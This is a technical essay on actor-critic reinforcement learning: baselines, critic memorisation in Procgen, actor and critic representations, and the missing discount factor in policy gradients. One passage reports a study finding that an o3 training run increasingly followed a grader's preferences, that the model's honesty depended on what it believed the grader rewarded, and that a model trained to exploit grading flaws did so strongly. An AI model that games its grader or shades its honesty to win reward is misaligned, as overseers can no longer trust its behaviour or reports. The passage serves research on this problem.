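Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, worked out how fast an actor can safely commit to an action. They considered an agent that happens to choose the same action a at every step. Its committal rate is the largest power α for which 1 − π(a), the probability of choosing any other action, shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α, where t is the number of steps.

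A rate of 1 is the dividing line. If the chance of trying something else at step t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of never having done so after T steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1),

which falls to zero, so the agent eventually tries another action. If the chance at step t is 1/(t + 1)², the probability of never having tried anything else stays above one half for ever. An agent that commits this fast to a poor action may never discover a better one.

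When all rewards are positive, natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite committal rate, which exceeds the threshold, because the probability of trying another action shrinks exponentially. With the policy's true value as the baseline, the rate is exactly 1. As the actor concentrates on one action, the policy's value approaches that action's reward, so the action's advantage shrinks and each further update has less effect.

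Mei and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient with this baseline reaches the best policy with probability 1. They extended the result to environments with many states, provided training can start in any of them. Lower variance can't explain the improvement, because the variance grows without limit as the policy becomes nearly deterministic, with or without the baseline.

The actor can take a very long time to reach the guaranteed result. In one simulation with 20 actions, the best action had a mean reward of about 0.97 and the second best about 0.95, with a lot of noise in each reward. The actor started with a probability of about 0.88 on the second-best action and needed about eight million updates to move away from it. Stopping training earlier would have left an actor that strongly favoured the wrong action. The proof also assumes that the baseline is the true value, whereas a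 real agent has only its critic's estimate.

### One critic for many environments

A critic can make reasonable predictions and still be a poor baseline if its input doesn't identify which environment the agent is in. Developers often train one policy and one critic on many versions of a task, such as different levels of a game. Two levels can look the same at some moment but lead to very different returns from then on.

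Liu and colleagues analysed this case. Let V(s,z) be the value of state s in environment z, and let q(z|s) be the probability that an agent in state s is in environment z. A critic that sees only s can do no better than the average:

V̄(s) = Σ_z q(z|s) V(s,z)

The value mismatch is the difference between the two:

e(s,z) = V(s,z) − V̄(s)

Calculating the advantage with the shared value instead of the environment's own value adds e(s,z) to it, so every action looks too good in an easy environment and too bad in a hard one.

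In the smallest example, an easy and a hard environment share one state and are equally likely. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one, while action 2 gives 0.9 and 0, so action 1 is better in both. Once the actor nearly always chooses action 1, the state's value is about 1 in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one, and the shared value is their average, about 0.6.

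| Environment | Action | Return | Advantage with the environment's own value | Advantage with the shared value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Easy | 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Hard | 2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

With the shared value, the actor becomes more likely to repeat the wrong action after trying it in the easy environment, and less likely to repeat the right action after trying it in the hard one. The averages over the two environments are still 0 for action 1 and −0.15 for action 2 in both columns, as the invariance proof requires.

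Liu and colleagues proved that, for bandits of this kind, the actor eventually learns the best action with either baseline. If the baseline is each environment's own value, every update after some point makes the best action more likely, whereas with the shared value, occasional updates always continue to make it less likely, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

One remedy is to tell the critic, but not the actor, which environment each piece of experience came from. One study tried this with PPO on all 16 Procgen games, training on 200 levels per game and testing on 600 new ones. Average returns on the new levels were 21.2% higher than with a shared critic when the critic adjusted its internal features for each level, and 40.8% higher when it had a separate output for each level. The benefit varied between games. With separate outputs, the score rose from 4.44 to 8.97 in Bossfight but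 fell from 0.24 to 0.20 in Heist.

Control experiments support the explanation. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, telling the critic which level it was in helped when the two levels had different gravity but not when they were identical. Adding a second output without this information did not help. In BipedalWalker, a simulated walking task, making the shared critic about five times larger did not close the gap.

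In the Procgen experiments, the actor and critic shared their image-processing layers, so a better critic could have improved the actor's features as well as its advantages. But better advantages alone can evidently make a large difference. In BipedalWalker, where the actor and critic had separate networks, the average return on new terrain still rose from 90.7 to 155.6 with the first kind of critic and to 190.4 with the second.

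These experiments measured returns, not which goals the actors had learned. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, which one the actor ends up pursuing might well depend on the path of learning, which the critic helps determine. This inference is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

### Does an actor "get" reward?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm uses the reward to change the model's parameters, but the model itself never observes it. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues that the common description of a trained agent as wanting reward, or acting to get it, is therefore wrong. It compares training to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, without ever giving any of them a biscuit. The essay restates part of an earlier argument known as "reward is not the optimization target".

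On this view, we should not be surprised when an agent learns a goal that differs from the reward. The essay's example is CoinRun, a game in which Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Rewarding agents for reaching the coin also selected for policies that always move right.

A standard PPO actor receives only the state as input, so the essay describes its mechanism correctly. If the designers stopped training the corridor agent and then removed the reward, it would keep walking right. Designers can also build agents that receive the latest reward as an input, and such an agent could learn to change course when an expected reward doesn't arrive.

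A common reply is that many actors share layers with a critic, and the critic does learn directly from reward. The parameters in the shared layers change in proportion to

A ∇log π(a|s) + c (y − V(s)) ∇V(s),

where A is the advantage estimate, y is the critic's target, and c is the weight that the designers give to the critic's error (0.5 in the Procgen runs by Liu and colleagues). The first term comes from the actor and the second from the critic. If every return rose by 100, the first term would stay the same on average, but the second would change the shared layers until the critic's predictions had risen by 100. The invariance proof covers only the first term, so shared layers do receive information about the level of reward that the actor's own updates leave out.

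Shared layers do carry information from the critic's updates to the actor, but this doesn't mean the actor will share the critic's preferences. The critic's updates build features that help predict the return. The actor's final layer, which turns those features into action probabilities, still learns only from updates weighted by the advantage. In the corridor, the shared layers could represent both the coin and the end wall, and the critic's output could rely mostly on the coin while the actor's relies mostly on the wall. If the wall predicts the return as well as the coin does, the critic's updates may even strengthen the feature for the wall.

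The essay also makes the stronger claim that a model will not learn the goal of getting more reward, because it never receives the reward as input. This does not follow from the mechanism, because a model may already have a concept of reward from other sources, and training can then strengthen behaviour that depends on that concept.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found evidence of this in language models. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the system that grades the model's answers preferred a certain style of code, while another authority, such as the developer, preferred the alternative. The other set reversed the two preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used that style showed how far the model followed the grader's preference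 over the other authority's.

They applied this test to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The model sided with the grader more and more as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, its preference between them stayed small and changed less. In another test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The late version's honesty in this test depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

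Højmark and colleagues tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. The gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

In these tests the models acted on beliefs about the grader that they had learned from text. Reward can therefore become something like a target for a model that never receives it as an input. The study's definition of reward-seeking covers both valuing the grader's approval for its own sake and valuing it as a means to something else, so the results do not show which of these the models did. An agent trained from scratch in a corridor or a simple video game has no text to learn about graders from. Its goals depend on which features of the state its updates come to associate with better actions.

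## Ranking actions needs less information than predicting returns

In the corridor, the rule "step right" gives the best action in every cell, so an actor can behave perfectly without using any feature of the state. A critic for the same policy must output four different values, from 0.729 to 1. The best constant prediction, about 0.86, has a root-mean-square error of about 0.10. To remove that error, the critic has to use a feature that changes from cell to cell.

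This difference suggests why an actor might follow a proxy while its critic tracks the reward. The actor can ignore the coin without earning less reward, but the critic needs the coin to predict the return unless something else in the training data predicts it equally well. In the original corridor the end wall does, so the critic can ignore the coin too.

### How functions that fit the corridor come apart

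Researchers call a learning problem underspecified when many functions fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere. In the corridor, the actor's and the critic's problems are both underspecified.

At least three rules for the actor fit the training corridor perfectly. In the changed corridor, the coin is in cell 2, the end wall has a gap, and the agent starts in cell 3. There, "step towards the coin" leads to the coin, "step right" leads to cell 7, and "step towards the end wall" leads to cell 5.

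At least three formulas for the critic also give exactly the correct values in training. The table shows what each formula predicts after the change if the critic extends it to the new cells.

| What the prediction depends on | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the coin | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Distance to cell 5, beside the old wall | 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 | 1 | 0.9 |
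| Position along the corridor | 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.37 |

Any of the three actors could have trained alongside any of the three critics. If the actor always steps right and the critic depends on the coin, the predictions fall with every step. If the critic depends on position instead, the predictions rise with every step, and the actor and critic agree on the wrong outcome. The actor could also head for the coin while the critic predicts the highest return beside the old wall.

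A critic that depends on the coin tracks the reward, but it is inaccurate for an actor that always steps right. It predicts a return of 1 in cell 3, although this actor will never turn back for the coin and so will earn nothing.

### Two Ninja levels that need the same action

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, described this asymmetry in Ninja, a Procgen game in which the goal is always to the agent's right. They compared two levels that open with the agent, bombs and platform in the same arrangement, but with a black background in one and a blue background in the other. The best action in both is to move right, but a PPO agent took 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 to finish the second. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10 and the discount factor is 0.999, so the opening states are worth about 9.8 and 9.5.

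The screen shows only part of the level, so the layout doesn't indicate how much of it remains. A critic trained on both levels can use the background as a clue, because it identifies the level. The agent's critic predicted a higher value for the shorter level. Such a critic could learn that black backgrounds go with high returns, which would be useless on a new level, where colour is unrelated to length.

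The actor can rank the actions without this information. Standing still for one step multiplies the eventual return by 0.999, so its advantage is about −0.0098 in the short level and −0.0095 in the long one. The levels' values differ by about 0.25, but these advantages differ by less than 0.001, and the actions rank in the same order in both levels.

Raileanu and Fergus found further signs that critics memorize levels. When they trained a PPO agent on 200 levels of Ninja, the critic's predictions rose almost linearly over an episode, as they would if they depended on the number of steps remaining. The predictions of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. In Ninja and two similar games, predictions for the opening screens of the same 200 levels also varied less when the agent had trained on more levels.

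In most Procgen games, agents trained on more levels scored better on new levels and had larger value errors. Raileanu and Fergus took this as evidence that accurate value predictions lead a shared network to overfit. The correlation is weak evidence, because adding levels makes memorization harder and also teaches the actor a more general policy. Larger value errors and better scores could therefore occur together without either causing the other.

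Their tests of different network designs are more direct. Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC) gives the actor and critic separate networks and trains the actor's network to predict advantages as well as choose actions. On a scale where PPO scores 100, DAAC averaged 131 on training levels and 162 on new ones. Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), which periodically trains the actor's network to predict values, did better on training levels, averaging 145, but worse on new ones, averaging 152. When Raileanu and Fergus changed DAAC so that the actor's network predicted values instead of advantages, its scores on new levels fell in most games.

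Separating the networks did not stop the critic from memorizing. DAAC's value predictions still rose almost linearly over an episode, although its advantage predictions did not. The design seems to have kept level-specific features out of the actor but left them in the critic.

Raileanu and Fergus also took 1,000 screens from training levels and gave each one ten new backgrounds. The features in DAAC's actor network changed less than those in PPO's shared network, but the action probabilities showed no significant difference between the methods. Raileanu and Fergus called the second result inconclusive, because several Procgen actions have the same effect and a policy can switch between them without behaving differently. The test therefore doesn't show that the actor's decisions depended less on the background.

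They also acknowledged that they had no firm theoretical explanation for why predicting advantages helps. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) still follows their argument, adopting DAAC because value predictions need task-specific details that could make a policy overfit.

### An assembly line with two useful descriptions

In Ninja, the critic needs everything the actor needs and more. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives an example in which the two need entirely different information. A network's representation is the list of numbers it computes from an observation before its last layers turn them into action probabilities or a value. The paper calls a representation optimal if it allows the lowest possible training loss with as few distinct internal states as possible.

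In their example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It can see the specifications, all the parts on the line and the next part to inspect. A correct decision earns a higher reward than a mistake. The episode ends when the agent has inspected every part, or earlier if it accepts a defective one. The number, order and specifications of the parts vary between levels.

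The optimal actor needs only two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The optimal critic must instead represent how many parts are left, because the value depends on that number. If a correct decision earns 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent makes no mistakes, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 with three parts left, 1.9 with two and 1 with one. The value is the same whether the next part is good or defective, because the agent will make the right decision either way.

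An actor that received only the optimal critic's representation could not tell good parts from defective ones. Garcin and colleagues note that its best policy would be to reject everything to avoid ending the episode early. A shared network with enough capacity could represent both kinds of information, but one with limited capacity might have to leave out some of what the actor needs.

The critic's information is also more specific to the level the agent is in, because only a level with many parts can have a high value. An actor can memorize levels too. For example, it could learn that a line with three objects must be level 1, where it should reject the triangle. This rule would work in training but fail on a new level with three objects.

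### What separate networks encode

To test whether trained networks specialize in this way, Garcin and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the corridor, an agent that always steps right visits cells 1 to 4 equally often. The correct value carries 2 bits of information about the cell because it identifies which of the four the agent is in, while the best action carries none because it is the same in every cell.

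They trained PPO and two related algorithms on the 16 Procgen games, with 200 levels per game. Each algorithm ran once with a representation shared by the actor and critic, and once with separate ones. After training, they recorded the representations at 4,096 moments of play and estimated four kinds of information in them. The table shows how PPO's estimates changed when the representations were separate.

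| What the representation gives information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return from the present state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Which states follow one another | −96% | +324% |

Most of this matches the assembly-line example, where the optimal actor's internal state gives no information about its next one, because a good part may be followed by either a good or a defective one. The optimal critic's next state is easy to predict, because the number of parts left falls by one each time. The other two algorithms specialized in a similar way.

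PPO with separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so the second network's extra parameters don't explain the benefit of separation. In earlier experiments cited by Raileanu and Fergus, however, separate networks made training drastically worse because the actor's own updates were too sparse and noisy to learn good features. Garcin and colleagues gave the critic nine passes over each batch and the actor only one, and details like these may determine whether separation helps.

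These measurements show what information can be extracted from a representation, but not which parts of it the final layers use. Even if a critic's representation identifies the level, its predictions might depend on that information heavily or hardly at all. The 35% increase is therefore evidence of specialization, but it doesn't measure this dependence.

Garcin and colleagues also used a bound on how much performance can fall between training levels and the full range of levels:

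average return on training levels − average return on all levels ≤ √(2D² I / n)

Here I is the information that the actor's representation carries about the training level, n is the number of training levels, and D is a constant at least twice as large as any return. With 200 levels and returns between 0 and 10, D can be 20, and the right-hand side is then 2√I. If the representation identifies every level, I is the natural logarithm of 200, about 5.3, and the bound is 4.6. If the representation carries no information about the level, the bound is zero. The critic's representation does not appear in the formula, so a separate critic can memorize levels without raising the actor's bound.

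The bound applies only when the new levels come from the same distribution as the training levels. Suppose the corridors vary in length but always have the coin at the right-hand end. An actor that always steps right carries no information about which corridor it is in and does equally well in new ones, but it walks away from a coin placed to its left. An actor can therefore generalize perfectly to new levels from the training distribution and still pursue a proxy.

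PPG trains the actor's network on values and still beats PPO on new levels, so value information does not always hurt the actor. Garcin and colleagues found that this training improved performance only when it used large, varied batches. They suggest that the actor benefits from features that hold across levels, whichever quantity it learns them from, and suffers from features specific to one level. In their experiments, training PPO's actor to predict advantages did not noticeably change its scores, which casts some doubt on the special role that Raileanu and Fergus gave to the advantage.

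### How the critic affects the data

Surprisingly, the table shows that the actor's representation carried 37% more information about returns when the networks were separate, even though nothing trained it to predict returns. The critic could influence the actor only through the advantage estimates.

Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The advantage estimates might have caused the actor to extract more value information from each observation, or they might have changed its behaviour so that it reached states whose observations contained more of it.

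To tell these apart, they divided the information in the actor's representation by the information available in the observations. The actor extracted about 89% of the available value information with a shared network and 90% with a separate one. This difference was not significant, but the observations themselves had become more informative about returns, apparently because the critic had biased the data that the agent collected.

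Garcin and colleagues' experiment on the critic is evidence against another explanation for this pattern, that better agents simply visit states whose returns are easier to predict. They added a training objective called MICo, which arranges the critic's internal states according to differences in value. In most cases, the agents then collected observations that carried more value information, but the agents tended to perform worse. Training the critic to predict the effects of actions likewise made the collected observations more informative about actions.

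The evidence against direct transfer from critic to actor is less complete. When MICo was applied to PPO's critic, the share of value information that the actor extracted did not change significantly, but the share of level information rose from 52% to 60%. The critic may therefore have affected both what the actor saw and what it learned to extract about levels.

The proof that a baseline leaves the actor's expected update unchanged doesn't rule out this influence. The proof covers only a single update, and the critic in these runs was more than a baseline because they used λ = 0.95. The actor and critic therefore don't learn independently, even with separate networks.

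### Predicting values without knowing what to do

Exact predictions of Q(s,a) for every action are enough to rank the actions, so ranking never needs more information than predicting these values. But PPO's critic predicts only V(s), which can leave out the information the actor needs to rank actions.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent on a line of whole numbers that must reach a given goal by steps of +1 or −1. The value depends only on the distance to the goal, and the best action depends only on its direction. A representation that keeps only the distance predicts every value perfectly, but it is the same for a goal one step to the left as for a goal one step to the right.

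Hyeon and colleagues proved that this can happen in general. Let A be the best action, G the goal, S the state, V the optimal value and Z a representation that is sufficient to calculate V. The information about the best action that Z has lost is

I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V).

The first term is the information the goal adds about the best action once the state and value are known. The second is how much of that information the representation keeps. Learning to predict V more accurately does not increase the second term.

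They then tested many representations in a small grid world where an agent picks up and moves two cubes. The world is simple enough that they could calculate every value and best action exactly. Representations that kept only the direction to the goal tended to succeed even though they discarded information about value, while one that kept only the optimal value performed poorly. The same problem appeared in simulated robot tasks, where the agent learned from recorded data to move cubes to given positions. With four cubes, the success rate rose from 1% to 28% when the goal representation came from training the actor instead of the critic.

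These agents pursued many different goals, so the direction of the goal mattered. In the original corridor, that direction never changes, so an actor can leave it out. How much information each function needs depends on the task.

The best policy can also be a simpler function than the optimal values. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) presents tasks based on calculating the output of a logic circuit. A neural network with a fixed number of layers and moderate width can represent the best policy for these tasks, but not the optimal values. An agent can know which gate to evaluate next without knowing the circuit's final output. In another family of tasks, based on problems such as satisfying many logical conditions at once, such networks can represent neither the best policy nor the optimal values.

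An expert's exact policy can also be harder to represent than its action values. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin et al., 2026) studies agents that learn by imitating an expert. The expert may choose arbitrarily between equally good actions or respond to details that don't affect the return. A copy of its policy must reproduce these choices, but its value function can ignore them. The paper constructs tasks where a value function with two adjustable numbers is enough, but any set of policies that includes every possible expert must be exponentially large. This is consistent with the corridor example, because choosing one good action is easier than reproducing every choice an expert makes.

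### When the critic has to use the coin

The argument that this asymmetry leads to different objectives works only if the critic, unlike the actor, has to use the coin. That depends on where the coin appears during training.

In the table, "needed" means that a function must use the coin to be perfect in training. The wall stays beside cell 5, and the agent has learned to take the shortest path to the coin.

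| Coin's position in training | Agent's starting cell | Coin needed by the actor? | Coin needed by the critic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cell 5 | 1 | No | No |
| Cell 3, 4 or 5 at random | 1 | No | Yes |
| Cell 1 or 5 at random | 3 | Yes | No |
| Any cell at random | Any other cell | Yes | Yes |

When the coin appears in cell 3, 4 or 5, stepping right still reaches it every time. But the return from cell 2 is now 1, 0.9 or 0.81, depending on where the coin is, and can't be predicted from the distance to the wall. This case best supports the argument. If the coin later appears behind the agent, an actor that always steps right will walk away from it, while the critic has at least learned that the return depends on the coin's position.

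Even here, the asymmetry allows the actor and critic to favour different outcomes but does not guarantee that they will. An actor that steps towards the coin does equally well in training, and the table does not rule it out. The critic was never trained on a coin behind the agent. It might predict the same return for a coin one step to the left as for one a step to the right, or its prediction might have little to do with distance.

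In some tasks, the actor needs more information than the critic. When the coin appears in cell 1 or 5 and the agent starts in cell 3, the actor needs the coin's location to choose a direction. Once the actor has learned the task, the critic can predict returns without that location, because cell 3 is always worth 0.9 and the next cell the agent visits, whether 2 or 4, is always worth 1. Earlier in training, the location would help the critic because the agent still sometimes walks the wrong way.

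The training levels of CoinRun resemble the first row, because the coin is always at the far end. The critic's targets are therefore as ambiguous as the actor's, so the asymmetry is no reason to expect the critic's predictions to follow the coin when someone moves it.

The table also assumes that no other feature reveals the coin's position. Suppose the walls were black whenever the coin was in cell 3, blue when it was in cell 4 and green when it was in cell 5. The critic could then predict every return from the wall colour and the cell number. The Ninja backgrounds work this way, and this becomes a practical problem when there are few enough training levels for a network to memorize them.

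Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that critics are especially prone to such memorization when they train on several levels. They measured stiffness, which is like the interference measure used by Bengio and colleagues but ignores the size of the gradients. When stiffness is low, learning about one state does little to improve predictions for others. In four Procgen games, the stiffness of PPG's critic fell as they increased the number of training levels towards 200. They suggest that when a fixed amount of experience is spread over more levels, the critic sees less of each one and relies more on memorizing individual states.

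This seems to conflict with Raileanu and Fergus, who found less sign of memorization in agents trained on more levels. But their comparison began at 200 levels and went up to 10,000. Critics may memorize more as the first levels are added and less once there are too many to memorize. The two studies also used different measures and algorithms, so this explanation is a guess.

Moon and colleagues then trained the critic with either a lower discount factor or a penalty on large predictions, to discourage it from fitting its targets too closely. Each change raised the average score across the Procgen games, on both training levels and new ones. Training the critic less often but on more data also raised its stiffness and improved scores. A critic that memorizes can evidently hurt the actor's performance, even when the two have separate networks.

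Critics can thus learn spurious features of their training levels that an actor does not need, and predicting returns does not make them generalize better. However, the features in these studies were mostly backgrounds and level lengths, and no experiment moved a rewarded object from its usual place to test whether the critic's predictions followed it.

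## Which states shape the critic and which shape the actor

The critic and the actor learn from the same visited states, but a state can matter a great deal to one and not at all to the other. On average, their updates are proportional to these two sums:

critic: Σₛ d(s) [y(s) − V(s)] ∇V(s)

actor: Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) A(s,a) ∇log π(a|s)

Here d(s) counts the visits to state s, and y(s) is the critic's average target there.

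The critic's sum weights each state's prediction error by its visit count. Every visited state with a wrong prediction contributes, and larger errors contribute more. For the same number of visits, an error of 0.4 adds 16 times as much to the squared error as an error of 0.1 and changes the prediction four times as much.

The actor's sum uses the advantage in place of the error. If every action in a state leads to the same expected return, all the advantages there are zero, so the state contributes nothing to the sum on average, however valuable it is and however often the agent visits it.

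### Nine corridor cells and a fork

For example, an agent might move through a one-way corridor of nine cells that ends in a fork. In the corridor, the actions "left" and "right" both move the agent one cell forward. At the fork, left leads to a coin worth 1 and right leads to an empty dead end. The discount factor is 0.9, and the actor chooses left or right with equal probability. The critic initially predicts 0 everywhere and trains on Monte Carlo targets.

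| States | Correct values | Share of the critic's squared error | Advantage of "left" | Share of the actor's expected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 1–3 | 0.19 to 0.24 | 12% | 0 | 0% |
| Cells 4–6 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 23% | 0 | 0% |
| Cells 7–9 | 0.36 to 0.45 | 43% | 0 | 0% |
| Fork | 0.5 | 22% | +0.5 | 100% |

The error here is the distance between the critic's predictions and the correct values, excluding noise in individual returns. More than three quarters of it comes from cells where the agent's choice makes no difference. When the actor learns to go left at the fork, all ten correct values double, so a policy change in one state requires the critic to revise every prediction.

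The zeros in the table are averages. If the actor learns from full returns, an agent that steps left in cell 9 and then finds the coin gets 0.9, which is 0.45 more than the cell's value. The update makes that left step more likely, although the step didn't affect whether the agent found the coin. If the agent misses the coin, the update makes the step less likely by about the same amount. These changes cancel over many episodes, but until then the actor's preferences in the corridor drift at random.

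The two updates therefore favour different features. As in the five-cell corridor, the critic needs to track distance and the actor does not.

If the coin is missing from half of the episodes, a critic that doesn't distinguish these episodes from the rest will make errors in all ten states. The actor can still go left every time, and episodes without a coin contribute nothing to its expected update. If the coin is always present but switches sides, then once the actor has learned the task, it needs the coin's location and the critic does not, as in the earlier example where the coin could be at either end of the five-cell corridor.

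### Evidence from trained networks

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) builds a Q-learning agent around a similar observation. The paper argues that the choice of action matters in only some states, whereas bootstrapping needs a good value estimate in every state. Its network computes the state's value and each action's advantage in separate streams, then combines them into action values.

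"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" mapped which parts of the screen most affected the network's value and advantage streams in Enduro, an Atari racing game. The value stream responded to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score. The advantage stream responded little to the screen until a car was immediately in front.

This resembles the corridor and the fork, but it is weak evidence about actor-critic agents. Q-learning trains both streams on the same error, so separate actor and critic losses cannot explain the difference. The published maps also show only two moments of play. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) examines researchers' claims based on such maps, including this one, and treats the maps as a source of hypotheses that need further tests.

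In language models, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, trained models to reason while updating the actor only at the 20% of tokens where its choice was least certain. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest than with updates at every token. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well either way. Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

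A few decision points may therefore account for most of what an actor learns. But high uncertainty doesn't imply a large advantage, because a model can be uncertain between two phrasings that lead to the same answer. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-uncertainty tokens served to plan the reasoning. The 80/20 experiments also used a training algorithm without a critic, so they can't compare a critic with the actor.

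Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), another method for training language models, shows the effect of equal returns more directly. It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) notes that such a group produces no update, and describes selecting prompts with a predicted success rate near one half to avoid wasting samples. A critic could still learn from the discarded prompts, because it would have to predict a high return for the easy ones and a low return for the hard ones.

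### The missing discount factor

So far d(s) has counted every visit equally. For the discounted return, however, the policy gradient theorem gives a visit at step t a weight of γᵗ:

∇J = E[Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ,aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The discounting inside Q weights rewards by how far they are from the agent's current step. The outer factor γᵗ discounts the decision at step t back to the start of the episode. The agent reaches the fork after nine steps, so the factor there is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. With γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would count less than 1% as much as the first decision.

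Most implementations drop the outer factor but keep a discounted critic. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, found that all eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO, omitted the factor. Only one of the eight original papers pointed this out.

Dropping γᵗ from the policy gradient makes the actor's and critic's state weights more alike, because PPO's critic loss doesn't contain γᵗ either. Restoring γᵗ would concentrate the actor's training on early states while the critic kept learning from the whole episode. But without γᵗ, the actor no longer follows the gradient of the discounted return that the critic predicts.

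### An update that is not the gradient of anything

Nota and Thomas used a two-state example to prove that the shortened update need not be the gradient of any other sensible objective. In state 1, action a leads to state 2 without a reward, and action b ends the episode. In state 2, action a earns a reward of 1, action b earns nothing, and both end the episode.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of action a in the two states. Each depends on its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂, through a sigmoid function, so p₁ changes with θ₁ at the rate p₁(1 − p₁). Without the outer factor, the expected updates to the two parameters are

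F₁ = γ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂

F₂ = p₁ p₂(1 − p₂)

If F₁ and F₂ were the partial derivatives of a smooth function, F₁ would change with θ₂ at the same rate as F₂ changes with θ₁. The first rate is γ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂), and the second is the same expression without γ. They differ whenever γ is below 1, so no such function exists. Restoring the outer factor γ in F₂ makes the rates equal, and the update is then the gradient of the discounted return, γp₁p₂.

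An update that fails this test can still reach a useful solution, as TD learning does when a linear critic reaches its fixed point. Nota and Thomas therefore built a second example to show that the actor can end up with the worst possible policy. A single parameter sets the probability p of action a in every state, and γ is 0. The last two columns of the table give each step's contribution to the expected update, in multiples of p(1 − p). A positive number makes action a more likely.

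| Step | Reward if the agent always chooses a | Reward if it always chooses b | Contribution with γᵗ | Contribution without γᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | −2 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | +100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +99 | −99 | +2 | −2 |

The third reward depends on the choice at step 2, but with γ = 0 the action values do not include it. Always choosing a gives a higher first reward and a higher total than always choosing b. Without the outer factor, however, the second step outweighs the first, and training moves the actor towards always choosing b.

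The example requires different states to share a parameter, as they do in a neural network or when an agent cannot tell two states apart. Its discount factor of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for values of 0.99 or higher if episodes are long enough. Their theorem concerns the update as the policy and its data change together, and in a revision of October 2026 they stress that it does not cover every complete algorithm. PPO, for instance, builds a temporary objective from each batch, and that objective has a gradient.

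*Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) gives an example with less extreme numbers. At each step the agent chooses 0 or 1. The reward is 0 for choosing 0, −0.75 for choosing 1 after a 0, and 0.25 for choosing 1 after a 1. The agent starts as if it had just chosen 0, γ is 0.5, and the probability p of choosing 1 is the same in every state.

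At p = 0.5, the update without γᵗ is zero, although the true gradient is −1/16. The same formulas imply that an actor starting between p = 0.5 and p = 0.75 will learn always to choose 0 with γᵗ, but always to choose 1 without it.

Always choosing 1 earns more in the long run, but its discounted return from the start is −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, compared with 0 for never choosing it. If the actor learned to always choose 1, an accurate critic would therefore predict a lower return at the start than if the actor had learned never to choose it. This disagreement can arise without a proxy or an unfamiliar environment.

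### Tests with PPO

In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022), Zhang, Laroche and colleagues tested how much the missing factor matters in practice. They trained PPO agents with separate actor and critic networks to control simulated robots, and averaged each learning curve over 30 runs.

The researchers first asked why developers discount the critic when they judge agents by undiscounted reward. The best discount factor for the critic was always below 1. One reason is that discounting makes the critic's targets less noisy, but the researchers found signs of another. They gave the critic extra samples of possible next states, which should have made its targets more accurate. This significantly worsened performance in four of six tasks when there was no discounting, but generally did not when γ = 0.99. The undiscounted critic apparently made poorer predictions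 for states it had not trained on.

The researchers then compared ordinary PPO with DisPPO, which restores γᵗ in the actor's loss and leaves the critic's loss unchanged. Ordinary PPO did better in eight of the 12 combinations of robot and discount factor they tested, even though they scored both versions by discounted return, the quantity that DisPPO's weighting is meant to improve.

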